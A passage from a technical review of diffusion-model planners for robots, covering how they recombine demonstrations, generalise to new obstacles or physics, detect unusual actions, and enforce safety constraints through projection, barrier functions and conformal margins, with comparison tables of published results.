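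*Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this gap for a general chain of three parts. Its planner avoids the formula. It represents a plan as a sequence of images, divided into short overlapping clips. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean version of every clip, measures the mismatch where the clips meet, and shifts the noisy clips to reduce it. The start and goal images anchor the two ends. An inverse dynamics model then turns the finished images into robot actions. ChronoForest, described earlier, also makes its corrections on clean estimates.

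The planner was tested on 100 pairs of starts and goals in four simulated scenes. Demonstrations covered 18 of the pairs but contained the fragments needed for the other 82. The table gives percentage success rates, first for demonstrated pairs and then for new ones. The diffusion policy in the second column received the goal as an input.

| Scene | Diffusion policy | CompDiffuser | Zhang and colleagues' planner |
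|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 96 → 42 | 60 → 51 | 97 → 96 |
| Drawer | 50 → 18 | 20 → 18 | 53 → 52 |
| Cube | 60 → 24 | 32 → 34 | 64 → 65 |
| Puzzle | 47 → 12 | 10 → 9 | 50 → 50 |

On new combinations, the diffusion policy's success rate fell by more than half in every scene, while the new planner's barely changed. DiffCollage failed nearly every time, even on demonstrated pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that its images were often blurry, which caused errors in the inverse dynamics model.

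On demonstrated pairs, the new planner was only 1 to 4 points better than the diffusion policy. Composition therefore removed most of the difficulty of recombining familiar pieces but did little to make each piece more reliable. Half the puzzle attempts failed whether or not the pair was new. On a real robot arm, the planner succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with demonstrated pairs and 18 of 20 with new ones. DiffCollage succeeded in 2 trials with demonstrated pairs and none with new ones.

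*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) identifies another flaw in common stitching methods. The combined adjustments to the segments are generally not the gradient of any function, so they don't correspond to a probability distribution over complete plans. Suppose the sampler pulls a number $x_1$ towards its neighbour $x_2$ with force $x_2 - x_1$ but doesn't adjust $x_2$. A true gradient would include the opposite pull on $x_2$, because the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function must agree.

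Sun and colleagues instead give each segment an energy and minimise the sum, which restores the missing reaction at the boundaries. The computation takes time proportional to the plan's length. They report the best success rates so far on a range of OGBench stitching tasks, at nearly the speed of the simpler methods.

### Unfamiliar states

A robot can reach states missing from its training data even when its surroundings haven't changed. In block stacking, a partly built tower for a new goal may be an arrangement that no demonstration contains. Janner and colleagues designed their stacking tests partly for this reason. Diffuser's partial success suggests that it could sometimes continue from such states. But the tests don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar state, because the goals were also new and the guidance supplied part of the solution.

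Overwriting the plan's first state with the current one makes the plan start in the right place, but the network still has to predict what can follow from a state absent from its training data.

### New obstacles

In *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model*, Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues (2025) tested a planner called GADGET in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained it on 10,000 scenes in which a robot arm had to avoid 10 to 16 floating spheres. GADGET takes a 3D map of the occupied space as an input and uses classifier-free guidance to strengthen the map's influence. A second guidance term follows the gradient of a safety penalty, which applies when a denoising step moves part of the arm too quickly towards an obstacle.

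The test scenes contained new arrangements of spheres, bins for picking up objects, or shelves. Each kind of scene had 1,000 problems. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Planner | Spheres | Bins | Shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET | 95.5 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| GADGET without the safety gradient | 79.9 | 85.2 | 74.2 |
| DP3, a diffusion policy that uses point clouds | 79.4 | 76.3 | 67.8 |
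| MPD, a diffusion planner without a scene input | 90.0 | 52.8 | 26.2 |
| Bi-RRT, a classical search method | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

MPD learns which paths are plausible and relies on a collision gradient to adapt them to the obstacles. This was enough among spheres but not among shelves. GADGET also takes the scene as input, which probably helps explain why it did better there. GADGET's safety gradient added 15.6 points among spheres, 7.0 in the bins and 5.9 on the shelves. The gain was largest among spheres, although Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues describe it as particularly large in the bins and shelves.

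The drop between columns doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. Without the safety gradient, GADGET did better in the bins than among the spheres it was trained on, so some of the new scenes may be easier. The success rate can also be high even when most paths fail, because a problem counted as solved if any of 30 generated paths reached the goal without a collision. If each path had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the planner would solve about 79 per cent of problems.

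Bi-RRT, which had supplied the training examples, remained more reliable and was faster, taking 0.22 to 0.37 seconds while GADGET took 0.59 to 0.77. GADGET's paths were shorter, though. Among spheres, the arm's joints moved 8.3 radians on average with GADGET, compared with 11.1 with Bi-RRT.

Better steering can help an existing model handle new obstacles. In *Prior-Constrained Explorative Guidance for Generalization in Diffusion Motion Planning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues changed how a trained MPD model searches for a path, without retraining it. At each denoising step, their method estimates the clean path, tries 5 or 15 small random changes to it, and moves the path towards a weighted average of these changes that favours those that lower the cost. Trying nearby paths can reveal a way round an obstacle where the ordinary gradient is flat. In the early steps, the method also adds smooth noise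 to keep the paths from all converging on the same route.

The table shows success rates in per cent with obstacles absent from the training data. GPMP is a classical method that optimises many initial paths.

| Environment | MPD | Kim and colleagues' method | GPMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense obstacles, 2D | 81.3 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| Narrow passages, 2D | 70.7 | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| Few obstacles, 2D | 82.7 | 98.7 | 100 |
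| Robot arm among spheres | 59.3 | 93.0 | 81.7 |

Since the new method uses the same diffusion model as MPD, the difference comes from the sampling procedure. Kim and colleagues report no success rates without the added obstacles, so we can't tell from the table how much the obstacles reduced performance. In both studies, the planner also had a usable map of its surroundings. A policy that works directly from camera images has an additional problem if somebody moves the camera, because even familiar objects then look different from how they did in training.

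### A different arm or different physics

Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues also trained GADGET on one seven-jointed arm and ran it on three others without retraining. Its success rate was 95.5 per cent on the original arm, 97.7 and 97.9 per cent on two versions of a second arm, and 89.7 per cent on the remaining one. MPD's success rate fell from 90.0 per cent on the original arm to between 38.9 and 55.8 per cent on the others. GADGET's safety gradient uses the dimensions of whichever arm is in use, which gives it some information about the new arm. However, all the arms have similar chains of joints, and the tests concerned the geometry of the path, not the forces needed to follow it.

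A change in physics is harder, because the same action then has a different effect. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots under altered gravity or friction. They had plenty of recordings under the old physics and only a few under the new. Their system, CEDGE, trains a diffusion model on the old recordings and steers it with

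$$\mathcal{E}(\tau) = \sum_t \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} \;-\; R(\tau) \;+\; \sum_t \log \mu(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The sampler favours plans with a low $\mathcal{E}$. The first term of $\mathcal{E}$ favours transitions that fit the new physics. The second favours a high return $R(\tau)$, in which later rewards carry less weight. The third counteracts the bias towards the recorded behaviour $\mu$.

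Two classifiers estimate the first term. Both predict whether a transition came from the old or the new physics, one from the whole transition and the other from the state and action alone. If the first gives odds of 3 to 1 for the new physics and the second gives even odds, the observed next state is three times as likely under the new physics as under the old.

Yang and colleagues multiplied gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 for each of four robots, which gave 32 settings. Diffuser, trained on both sets of recordings, averaged a normalised score of 27.1, and the CEDGE planner averaged 28.4. Although the average gain was small, the planners' scores differed widely in individual settings. CEDGE scored higher than Diffuser in 16 settings and lower in the other 16, including seven of the eight with the four-legged Ant.

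One possible reason is that reweighting works only if the old recordings contain some transitions that fit the new physics. In a deterministic simulator, a jump under the old gravity almost never ends exactly where the same jump would end under the new gravity. The planner then has to generate transitions to which its diffusion model assigns almost no probability.

Diffuser generally scored lower when the physics changed more. On Walker2d, it scored 64.4 when friction was halved and 48.4 when it was doubled, but only 9.3 at a tenth of normal friction and 4.5 at five times normal. There are no scores under normal physics for comparison, and extreme friction may make walking harder for any controller.

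The generated trajectories were more useful as training data. Yang and colleagues kept those that best fitted the new physics and had the highest predicted return, then trained an ordinary policy on them and the few new recordings. This policy averaged 47.0, compared with 44.6 for the best earlier method. But it scored only 2.5 on HalfCheetah at half gravity, while a policy trained on the old recordings alone scored 45.0.

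### Noticing trouble while the robot runs

If a planner has a map, a collision check can reject bad plans before the robot moves. But a plan that passes the check can still fail, as Kim and colleagues' final test shows. They gave five planners ten attempts each at placing an object on a shelf with an obstacle in the way. In 27 of the 50 attempts, the planner found at least one path that passed the check in its own model of the scene, but only 17 attempts produced a path that also worked in a physics simulator. GPMP passed its check four times but never succeeded in the simulator, because its paths required movements that the arm could not make.

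Other methods look for unusual behaviour instead of collisions. Sun and Cheng (2026), in *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, use a likelihood-ratio test (LRT) to decide how strongly to guide each action. They label the fifth of recorded actions with the highest estimated advantage as good. Their network makes two predictions at each denoising step, one learned from all the actions and one from only the good actions. These predictions give two bell curves for the next, less noisy action $x$, with means $m_{\text{all}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The sampler adds up the evidence for the second curve over the denoising steps:

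$$\ell = \sum \frac{\lVert x - m_{\text{all}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x - m_{\text{good}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When $\ell$ is well below a threshold, the sampler stays close to the prediction from all actions. As $\ell$ passes the threshold, a smooth gate moves the sampler towards the prediction from good actions.

To set the threshold, Sun and Cheng run the sampler 3,000 to 5,000 times on held-out states and choose the value that $\ell$ exceeds in a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs. They prove that, with 95 per cent confidence, the rate on similar states will be at most

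$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs. With 5,000 runs, the second term is 1.9 percentage points. This is a useful margin for $\alpha = 20$ per cent but a very loose one for 0.1 per cent, the smallest value they tried. Guaranteeing that rate to within 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million runs. In their experiments, the measured rates followed the targets closely.

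In effect, $\alpha$ sets how often the gate opens in familiar states. Sun and Cheng describe it as the rate of false activations, but their calibration, as printed, runs the complete sampler, including the gate, and doesn't check whether opening the gate was a mistake.

They compared the gate with ordinary guidance by a critic's gradient. They counted an action as unusual if it was too far from the actions recorded in the 50 most similar states. In the table, returns are raw scores, and each method uses the setting that gave it the highest return.

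| Recordings | Return: gate | Return: critic gradient | Unusual actions: gate | Unusual actions: critic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| Walker2d, mixed | 315 | 373 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Hopper, medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Walker2d, medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.8% | 5.3% |

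With the mixed recordings, the gate greatly reduced unusual actions and lowered the return modestly. With the medium recordings, it lowered the return much more and reduced unusual actions less. On the last dataset, it achieved a quarter of the return and produced twice as many unusual actions. Combining the gate with the critic gradient gave the highest return on all six datasets, but the gain over the gradient alone was at most 7 per cent. Sun and Cheng tried 25 settings for the combination and only 5 for each separate method, so the combination had more chances to do well.

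The test evaluates actions, not the robot's state. Its calibration applies only to states like those used to set the threshold. In an unfamiliar state, both predictions may be wrong, and $\ell$ can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the action.

An alarm that stops the robot would also need a much stricter threshold than one that adjusts a single action. If each decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 87 per cent of successful runs with 200 decisions would include at least one. Engineers can avoid this by using complete successful runs to set the threshold. They can also use those runs to measure how often the alarm would interrupt a successful robot, but they need failed runs to measure how many failures it catches.

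## What can be guaranteed about a generated trajectory?

When a robot works near people, its engineers want to know that a particular plan stays out of a forbidden area, and that the robot will also stay out when it executes the plan. A low average collision rate doesn't guarantee either, and neither do gradient guidance and conditioning inputs.

### Why guidance and conditioning fall short

If a planned position $x$ follows a standard bell curve in the recordings and must not pass a wall at $x = 1$, 16 per cent of samples pass the wall without guidance. A constant push of strength $\lambda$ away from the wall moves the centre of the curve to $-\lambda$, which lowers the rate to 2.3 per cent at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.13 per cent at $\lambda = 2$, but never to zero. If a plan contained 100 such positions, all independent, 13 per cent of plans would still cross the wall at $\lambda = 2$, even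 though the average position would be two standard deviations from the mean of the recordings. A penalty that acts only near the wall disturbs the plan less, but any finite penalty leaves the forbidden positions some probability.

When a rule is supplied as a conditioning input, the sampler never checks the finished plan against it, as with SDGD's cost limits. In *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints*, Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig (2024) likewise conclude that conditioning and changes to the training loss can encourage a constraint but not guarantee it.

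Generating plans until one passes a check would work, but if one plan in 10,000 passes, this takes 10,000 plans on average.

### Projection onto the permitted plans

A more direct method replaces any forbidden plan with the nearest permitted one. If $C$ is the set of permitted plans, the projection of a plan $z$ and the modified denoising step are

$$\Pi_C(z) = \arg\min_{x \in C} \lVert x - z\rVert^2, \qquad \tau^{i-1} = \Pi_C\big(\mu_\theta(\tau^i) + \sigma_i\,\epsilon\big).$$

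A projection replaces a plan with the nearest one that satisfies a constraint. When this is the last operation, the finished plan satisfies the constraint however bad the network is. With a wall at 1, for example, a proposed position of 1.4 becomes 1, while 0.6 stays as it is. Overwriting the start and goal with their required values is the simplest case, since the rest of the plan doesn't need to change. LoMAP's projection instead moves plans towards recorded data and doesn't enforce an explicit constraint.

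Projection is closely related to classifier guidance. Suppose the guide function penalises a plan by $d^2/2\sigma_i^2$, where $d$ is its distance from $C$. At the mean $\mu$, the gradient of the guide function is $(\Pi_C(\mu) - \mu)/\sigma_i^2$. Guidance multiplies this gradient by the variance $\sigma_i^2$, which moves the mean exactly to $\Pi_C(\mu)$. Römer and colleagues use this argument to justify projecting during denoising, but it relies on a first-order approximation. The noise added after the mean is moved can also push the plan out of $C$ again, so their planner projects after adding the noise.

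The guarantee doesn't cover the distribution of the plans. If the sampler projected only the finished position in the wall example, 16 per cent of samples would sit exactly at the wall, when they should be spread over the permitted positions. Projecting earlier lets the remaining denoising steps adjust the rest of the plan. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) projects throughout denoising, but Römer and colleagues consider this too slow for a robot that must make one decision after another.

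All of this is simplest when $C$ is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every plan then has exactly one nearest permitted plan. An obstacle usually makes the set non-convex. If the robot must stay out of the region between −1 and 1, a position of 0.1 projects to 1 and a position of −0.1 projects to −1, so a little noise can change which side it ends up on. Two neighbouring states in the same plan can also land on opposite sides, in which case both are permitted but the robot would have to pass through the obstacle to move between them. In larger problems, the solver may also stop at a permitted plan that isn't the nearest, or find none at all, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

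### Charging a price for violations

Projection can be slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every denoising step. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two methods that need less computation and work on an already trained model. Both use a constraint function $g$, which is positive when a plan violates the constraint, and search for the distribution closest to the model's own for which the average of $g$ is at most zero.

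The primal-dual method gives violations a price $\lambda$ and updates the plan and the price in turn:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\beta_i}{2}\big(\nabla \log p_i(\tau) - \lambda \nabla g(\tau)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g]\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average violation $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is positive and falls when it is negative. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation, with a strength $\rho$ that grows during denoising. The resulting correction has strength $\max(0, \lambda + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[g])$, so it responds to a violation immediately, before $\lambda$ has risen.

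A constraint on the average can permit many unsafe plans. In the wall example, $g = x - 1$ already averages −1 without steering, so the Lagrange multiplier stays at zero and 16 per cent of samples still pass the wall. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting only the positive part of $g$, which would rule out violations. To make this differentiable, they replace it with $g/(1+e^{-g})$. But this function is slightly negative for safe plans, so they can still offset unsafe ones. In the wall example it averages about −0.13, so the sampler would again apply no steering.

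The convergence theorem for the primal-dual method also requires the number of denoising steps to go to infinity, and it guarantees only a locally optimal solution. Still, the primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods both did well in practice. In the smaller of two mazes with added obstacles, the total constraint violation in a plan averaged 7.3 for Diffuser, 1.1 for a model given the constraint as an input, 0.013 for the primal-dual method and 0.002 for the augmented Lagrangian. Projection reduced the violation to zero but took about six times as long per denoising step as the primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods.

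### Barriers in denoising time

Control engineers have an older tool for keeping a machine inside a safe region. A control barrier function $b(x)$ is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The distance to a wall is one example. In its simplest form, the controller must satisfy

$$\dot b \ge -\alpha b,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 20 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. At the wall it may not approach any further, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there.

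Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this condition to denoising instead of to the robot's movement. Here $\dot b$ measures how the safety of a planned state changes as the noise disappears. At each denoising step, the network proposes a change $v_k$ to each planned state $x_k$, and the program solves

$$\min_u \sum_k \lVert u_k - v_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x_k)^\top u_k + \alpha\, b(x_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } k.$$

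This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It changes the network's proposal as little as the safety condition allows.

Denoising starts from pure noise, so many of the states begin outside the safe region. The condition then forces $b$ to rise, and an initial violation of 1 shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha s}$ after denoising time $s$. This bound approaches zero but doesn't reach it in finite time, so Xiao and colleagues' proof requires a sufficiently large number of steps.

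Their time-varying version avoids this gap. It requires $b \ge \gamma$, where the limit $\gamma$ starts at or below the initial value of $b$ and rises to zero by the end of denoising. If a state starts at $b = -3$, the limit can also start at −3, and the state must then stay at or above the limit as it rises. If the denoising steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the finished state is safe.

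The basic version can also trap a plan. Once a state has become safe, it can't become unsafe again, so if early noise puts it on the wrong side of an obstacle, it can't move through to the other side. The time-varying version helps because the limit is loose at first. A third version allows violations early on, gradually removes the allowance, and adds denoising steps at the end to repair the plan.

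Xiao and colleagues tested all three in a maze with two added forbidden regions. Diffuser's plans went well inside both regions, with safety values of −0.98 and −0.89, whereas the safe versions violated the limits by less than a millionth. The safe versions averaged scores of 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 1.02 for Diffuser, although scores varied widely between runs. Ordinary guidance away from the regions still violated both limits and scored 0.50. The safety condition raised the time per denoising step from 0.007 to about 0.106 seconds, so a plan that needs 256 denoising steps takes about 27 seconds.

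*CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) describes SafeDiffuser's guarantee as applying to the diffusion process. The guarantee does not cover the robot's own motion, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control.

### A safe plan is not a safe execution

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap. They applied a barrier condition between consecutive planned states and used an inverse dynamics model to find the actions. The approach assumes that such a model exists and that actions have no limits, although real motors have them. In one test, a simulated Hopper had to keep a joint's speed within bounds. In another, a rolling ball had to avoid a moving obstacle, and the planner could observe the obstacle's current state but didn't know how it would move.

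| Method | Violations in Hopper's plans | Violations in Hopper's motion | Violation rate of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 37.7% |
| Constraint as an input | 1.06 | 1.38 | 33.1% |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 25.8% |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.2% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.6% |

Projection removed every violation from Hopper's plans, but some remained in its actual motion. With the ball, projection did far worse than the two methods with weaker guarantees. This may be because projection leaves plans exactly on the edge of the permitted region, where even a tiny error or movement of the obstacle can cause a violation. Zhang and colleagues did find, in a two-dimensional example, that projected samples gathered at the edge, while samples from the other methods were more spread out.

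A plan that looks safe can fail in execution for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Projection may change the planned states without changing the actions to match, the model of the robot may be slightly wrong, or an obstacle may move.

### Adding the dynamics and a safety margin

DPCC, a planner by Römer and colleagues, projects onto plans that satisfy the constraints and obey a model of the robot, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, so projection changes the states and actions together. The real robot will not follow the model exactly, so DPCC also shrinks the permitted region. If the model's error in one time step is never larger than $\gamma$, and the planned next state is at least $\gamma$ inside the edge of the original region, the actual next state must be permitted. The robot executes one action and then replans, and the same argument applies to the next step.

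This gives a guarantee about execution, but it has two demanding conditions. The bound $\gamma$ must hold, and a permitted plan must exist at every time step. The second condition can fail suddenly. For example, a vehicle that needs ten time steps to stop but plans only eight ahead can satisfy the constraints until a wall comes within those eight steps, and then no permitted plan remains. Even when a permitted plan exists, the solver must find it, which is harder when obstacles make the set of permitted plans non-convex, as they did in Römer and colleagues' tests.

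In those tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a line without entering forbidden areas. Römer and colleagues added the areas after training, and at most about a tenth of the demonstrations avoided them. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a violation.

| Method | Without a margin | With a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 7 | – |
| Gradient guidance | 9 | 13 |
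| Projection without the dynamics | 7 | 7 |
| Projection with the dynamics, after denoising only | 32 | 96 |
| DPCC, projection with the dynamics throughout | 49 | 98 |

Projection without the dynamics did no better than ignoring the constraints. When the planner had both a model and a margin, projecting throughout denoising added only two percentage points, but it also cut the arm's average time to reach the goal from 79 time steps to 69. Choosing an action took about 80 milliseconds.

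The result fell short of 100 per cent even though the theorem allows no violations. Römer and colleagues had estimated $\gamma$ from 100 runs without the constraints, so it was not a proven bound. When they gave the model a time step four times too long, the success rate fell to 77 per cent.

### Following a simulator

Römer and colleagues wrote down a simple formula for their arm's motion. For a legged robot, engineers may have only a simulator that returns the next state for any action, without a formula. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a simulator to make plans physically possible, but doesn't address obstacles or other safety limits.

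Their basic method starts from the current state and simulates every combination of extreme motor commands, which is 8 for Hopper's three motors. It treats the resulting states as the corners of a region and moves the planned next state to the nearest point in that region. It then repeats the procedure from the corrected state. For example, if a joint's speed can change by at most 0.1 per time step and the plan jumps from 1.0 to 1.3, the method changes 1.3 to 1.1 and starts the next step from 1.1.

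Correcting one state at a time can lead the plan further and further from the intended motion. The region may also contain unreachable states. For example, motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, so the states between two reachable ones may be unreachable.

A better version has the diffusion model generate actions as well as states. A small network adjusts each action to bring the simulated next state closer to the planned one. The simulator's output then replaces the planned state, so the final trajectory is guaranteed to follow the simulator's dynamics.

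Bouvier and colleagues executed whole plans without replanning and measured the average survival rate, which reflects how long the robot stays up before it falls. This version raised the rate from 50 to 72 per cent for Hopper and from 58 to 86 per cent for Walker. Obeying physics wasn't enough to keep the robot up. A model that generated only actions also gave physically possible plans, but its survival rate with Hopper was 25 per cent.

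The timing of the corrections also mattered. In a separate Hopper test, the average survival rate was 65 per cent when the corrections began at low noise levels and 27 per cent when they applied at every level. At high noise levels the trajectory is nearly random, so making it physically possible still gives a poor start for a plan. Adding the corrections to training made little difference.

Bouvier and colleagues also tested their method on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, which had to walk 3 metres within a corridor 1 metre wide. With their method, the robot succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 with an ordinary diffusion policy. Each method's 30 trials used only three different plans, repeated ten times each. The failures show the limits of a guarantee that assumes a perfect simulator.

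### Giving the solver a better start

Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a short plan under explicit constraints and executes its first action. DPCC's projection works in much the same way, and it may fail if the solver starts from a poor plan generated by the diffusion model. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş et al., 2026) therefore steers the plan before projecting it. One gradient comes from a barrier function and pushes the plan away from obstacles. Another comes from a control Lyapunov function, which requires the distance to the goal to shrink by a fixed fraction at each time step. An MPC solver then projects the plan to enforce the obstacle constraints and the robot's dynamics, but only from halfway through denoising, when the plan is no longer mostly noise.

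Sayar and colleagues compared their planner with DPCC and with *CoBL-Diffusion*, which uses both kinds of gradient but no projection. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal safely. The DPCC results are for the version that executes whichever plan projection changed least.

| Obstacles | D-SafeMPC | DPCC | DPCC with a margin | *CoBL-Diffusion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 80.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
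| Moving, first setting | 100 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Moving, second setting | 87.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Moving, third setting | 92.5 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 |

With static obstacles, *CoBL-Diffusion* reached the goal every time but almost never safely. This again shows that barrier functions guarantee little when they only supply a gradient. D-SafeMPC did best with moving obstacles. But each result comes from only 20 evaluations, and the planner knew the obstacles' future positions, which a robot among people would have to predict.

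Unlike DPCC, D-SafeMPC doesn't allow for model error in its constraints. If the solver succeeds, the plan obeys the model and avoids the predicted obstacles, but the robot's actual motion may not. Sayar and colleagues also ran both methods on a real Franka arm but give no success rates.

### Guided denoising as constrained optimisation

The methods so far all need an explicit description of what is permitted. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, ask what follows if the recordings themselves define it. Their method evaluates the task gradient first and denoises afterwards:

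$$\tau^{i-1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\tau^i + \varepsilon\, D_i\big(\tau^i - \eta \nabla f(\tau^i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the objective to minimise, $\eta$ is the size of the gradient step, $D_i$ is the network's estimate of the clean plan, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which the noise level falls at each step. Ordinary guidance adds the gradient after denoising, so the network can't correct the gradient's effect in the same step.

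The case where the permitted plans form a bounded convex set and the recordings fill it shows why the order matters. A perfect denoiser returns an average of permitted plans, which is itself permitted because the set is convex. The new plan is therefore a mixture of the old plan and a permitted one, so its distance from the set is at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the old plan's distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, less than 2 per cent of the original distance remains after 200 steps, however large the gradient was.

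The paper also proves that the projected plan approaches the best permitted plan if the cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Every run then approaches the same plan, which is useful for optimisation but loses the variety that diffusion models offer. For smooth non-convex costs, the guarantee covers only the best intermediate plan, which is not necessarily the final one. A further result applies to curved surfaces only once the plan is already close to the surface and the noise is low, so it does not cover the early steps, which determine which of two routes the plan takes.

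The assumptions are hard to meet on a robot. The denoiser must be exact, but a large gradient can push the plan into regions where a real network is least reliable. The recordings must also represent the permitted set, so the theory doesn't cover a wall that someone adds later. The proofs apply only to deterministic sampling with one noise schedule.

In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to follow a path. On the hardest path, plans made with ordinary guidance had an average cost of 0.05, but executing their actions gave a cost of 3.88. With the new method, the planned cost was 0.02 and the executed cost was 0.18. The squared error between planned and executed states was 2.87 with ordinary guidance, 0.59 with the new method and 0.21 without guidance. On three locomotion datasets, the new method improved the normalised score by less than two points.

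### Conformal prediction

DPCC's guarantee needs a bound on the model's error that always holds, which engineers can rarely prove. Conformal prediction replaces it with a bound that holds at a chosen rate. Engineers run the robot $n$ times and record one error for each run, such as the largest distance between a planned next state and the actual one. They sort the errors and use the $k$-th smallest as the safety margin, where

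$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the failure rate they accept. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, they use the 95th smallest error. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 5 per cent of the time. The argument doesn't require an accurate diffusion model, but a poor model leads to a large margin, which may block every route to the goal.

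The requirement that the runs be alike is called exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new runs does not change their joint probability. This requirement can easily fail, as it can in DPCC. If Römer and colleagues had set $\gamma$ to the largest error in their 100 runs, an exchangeable new run would exceed it with a probability of at most 1 in 101. But those runs had no constraints, and DPCC's constraints send the arm along less common routes, where the model may be less accurate.

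A changed environment can also break the guarantee. If a tenth of new runs take place on a slippery floor where the error always exceeds the margin, a 5 per cent failure rate becomes 14.5 per cent. Even if the environment stays the same, the guarantee limits only the average failure rate over all runs. A robot could fail every time in one kind of room and still meet a 5 per cent limit if such rooms make up 5 per cent of its work.

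### The guarantees compared

The measured results in this table come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the theory gives | Plan or execution | Measured violations | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in *Constrained Diffusers* | Known constraint; the solver finds a permitted plan | The finished plan satisfies the constraint | Plan | None in Hopper's plans; 0.29 in its motion, against 2.61 for Diffuser | Hopper's reward fell by 1% |
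| Primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian | Differentiable constraint; unlimited denoising steps | A locally best distribution that satisfies the constraint on average | Plan | 0.10 and 0.08 in Hopper's plans; 0.43 and 0.38 in its motion | Hopper's reward fell by 1% |
| SafeDiffuser | Known, differentiable constraint; small denoising steps | The planned states end in the safe region | Plan | Less than a millionth in maze plans | Maze score fell by 21–25% |
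| DDAT | Perfect simulator | The plan obeys the simulator's physics, in the version that runs each action | Plan; execution only if the simulator is exact | No departures from the simulated physics | Successful walks rose from 10 to 23 of 30 |
| DPCC | Bounded model error; a permitted plan always exists and the solver finds it | Every state the robot reaches is permitted | Execution | 2% of runs failed to reach the goal without a violation | The arm still reached the goal every time |
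| D-SafeMPC | Known dynamics and obstacle paths; the solver succeeds | The plan satisfies the model's constraints | Plan | 0–20% of runs failed to reach the goal safely | Reached the goal more often than Diffuser in all four settings |
| *Denoising as Projection* | Exact denoiser; recordings represent the permitted set | In the convex case, the plan approaches the permitted set | Plan | Squared error between plan and execution of 0.59, against 2.87 for ordinary guidance | Cost of execution fell from 3.88 to 0.18 |
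| Conformal margin | New runs resemble the calibration runs | The error exceeds the margin in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs | Execution, if the calibration errors come from executed runs | Depends on $\alpha$ | A larger margin blocks more routes |

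## How well does steering work on robots and in driving?

Tests on real robots are much smaller than simulated ones. A lab may run only 10 or 20 trials per method. If a method succeeds in 9 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to almost 100 per cent. The researchers who run the trials usually also designed the method. In driving, the main measured results come from simulators.

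### A humanoid steered by cost functions

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) steered a Unitree G1 humanoid with one diffusion model and a different cost function for each task. They first trained controllers in simulation to copy recorded human movements, then trained the diffusion model on recordings of those controllers at work. The model generates 16 future states and 8 future actions at a time.

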